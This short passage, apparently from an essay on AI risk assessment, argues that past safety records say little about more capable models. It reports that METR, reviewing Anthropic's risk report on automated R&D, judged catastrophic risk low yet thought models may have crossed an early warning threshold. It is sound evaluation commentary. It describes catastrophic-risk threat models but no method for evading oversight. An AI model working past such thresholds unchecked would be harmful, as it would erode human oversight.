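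If models have been safe partly because they could not have caused a catastrophe, their safety record is weak evidence about more capable models. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
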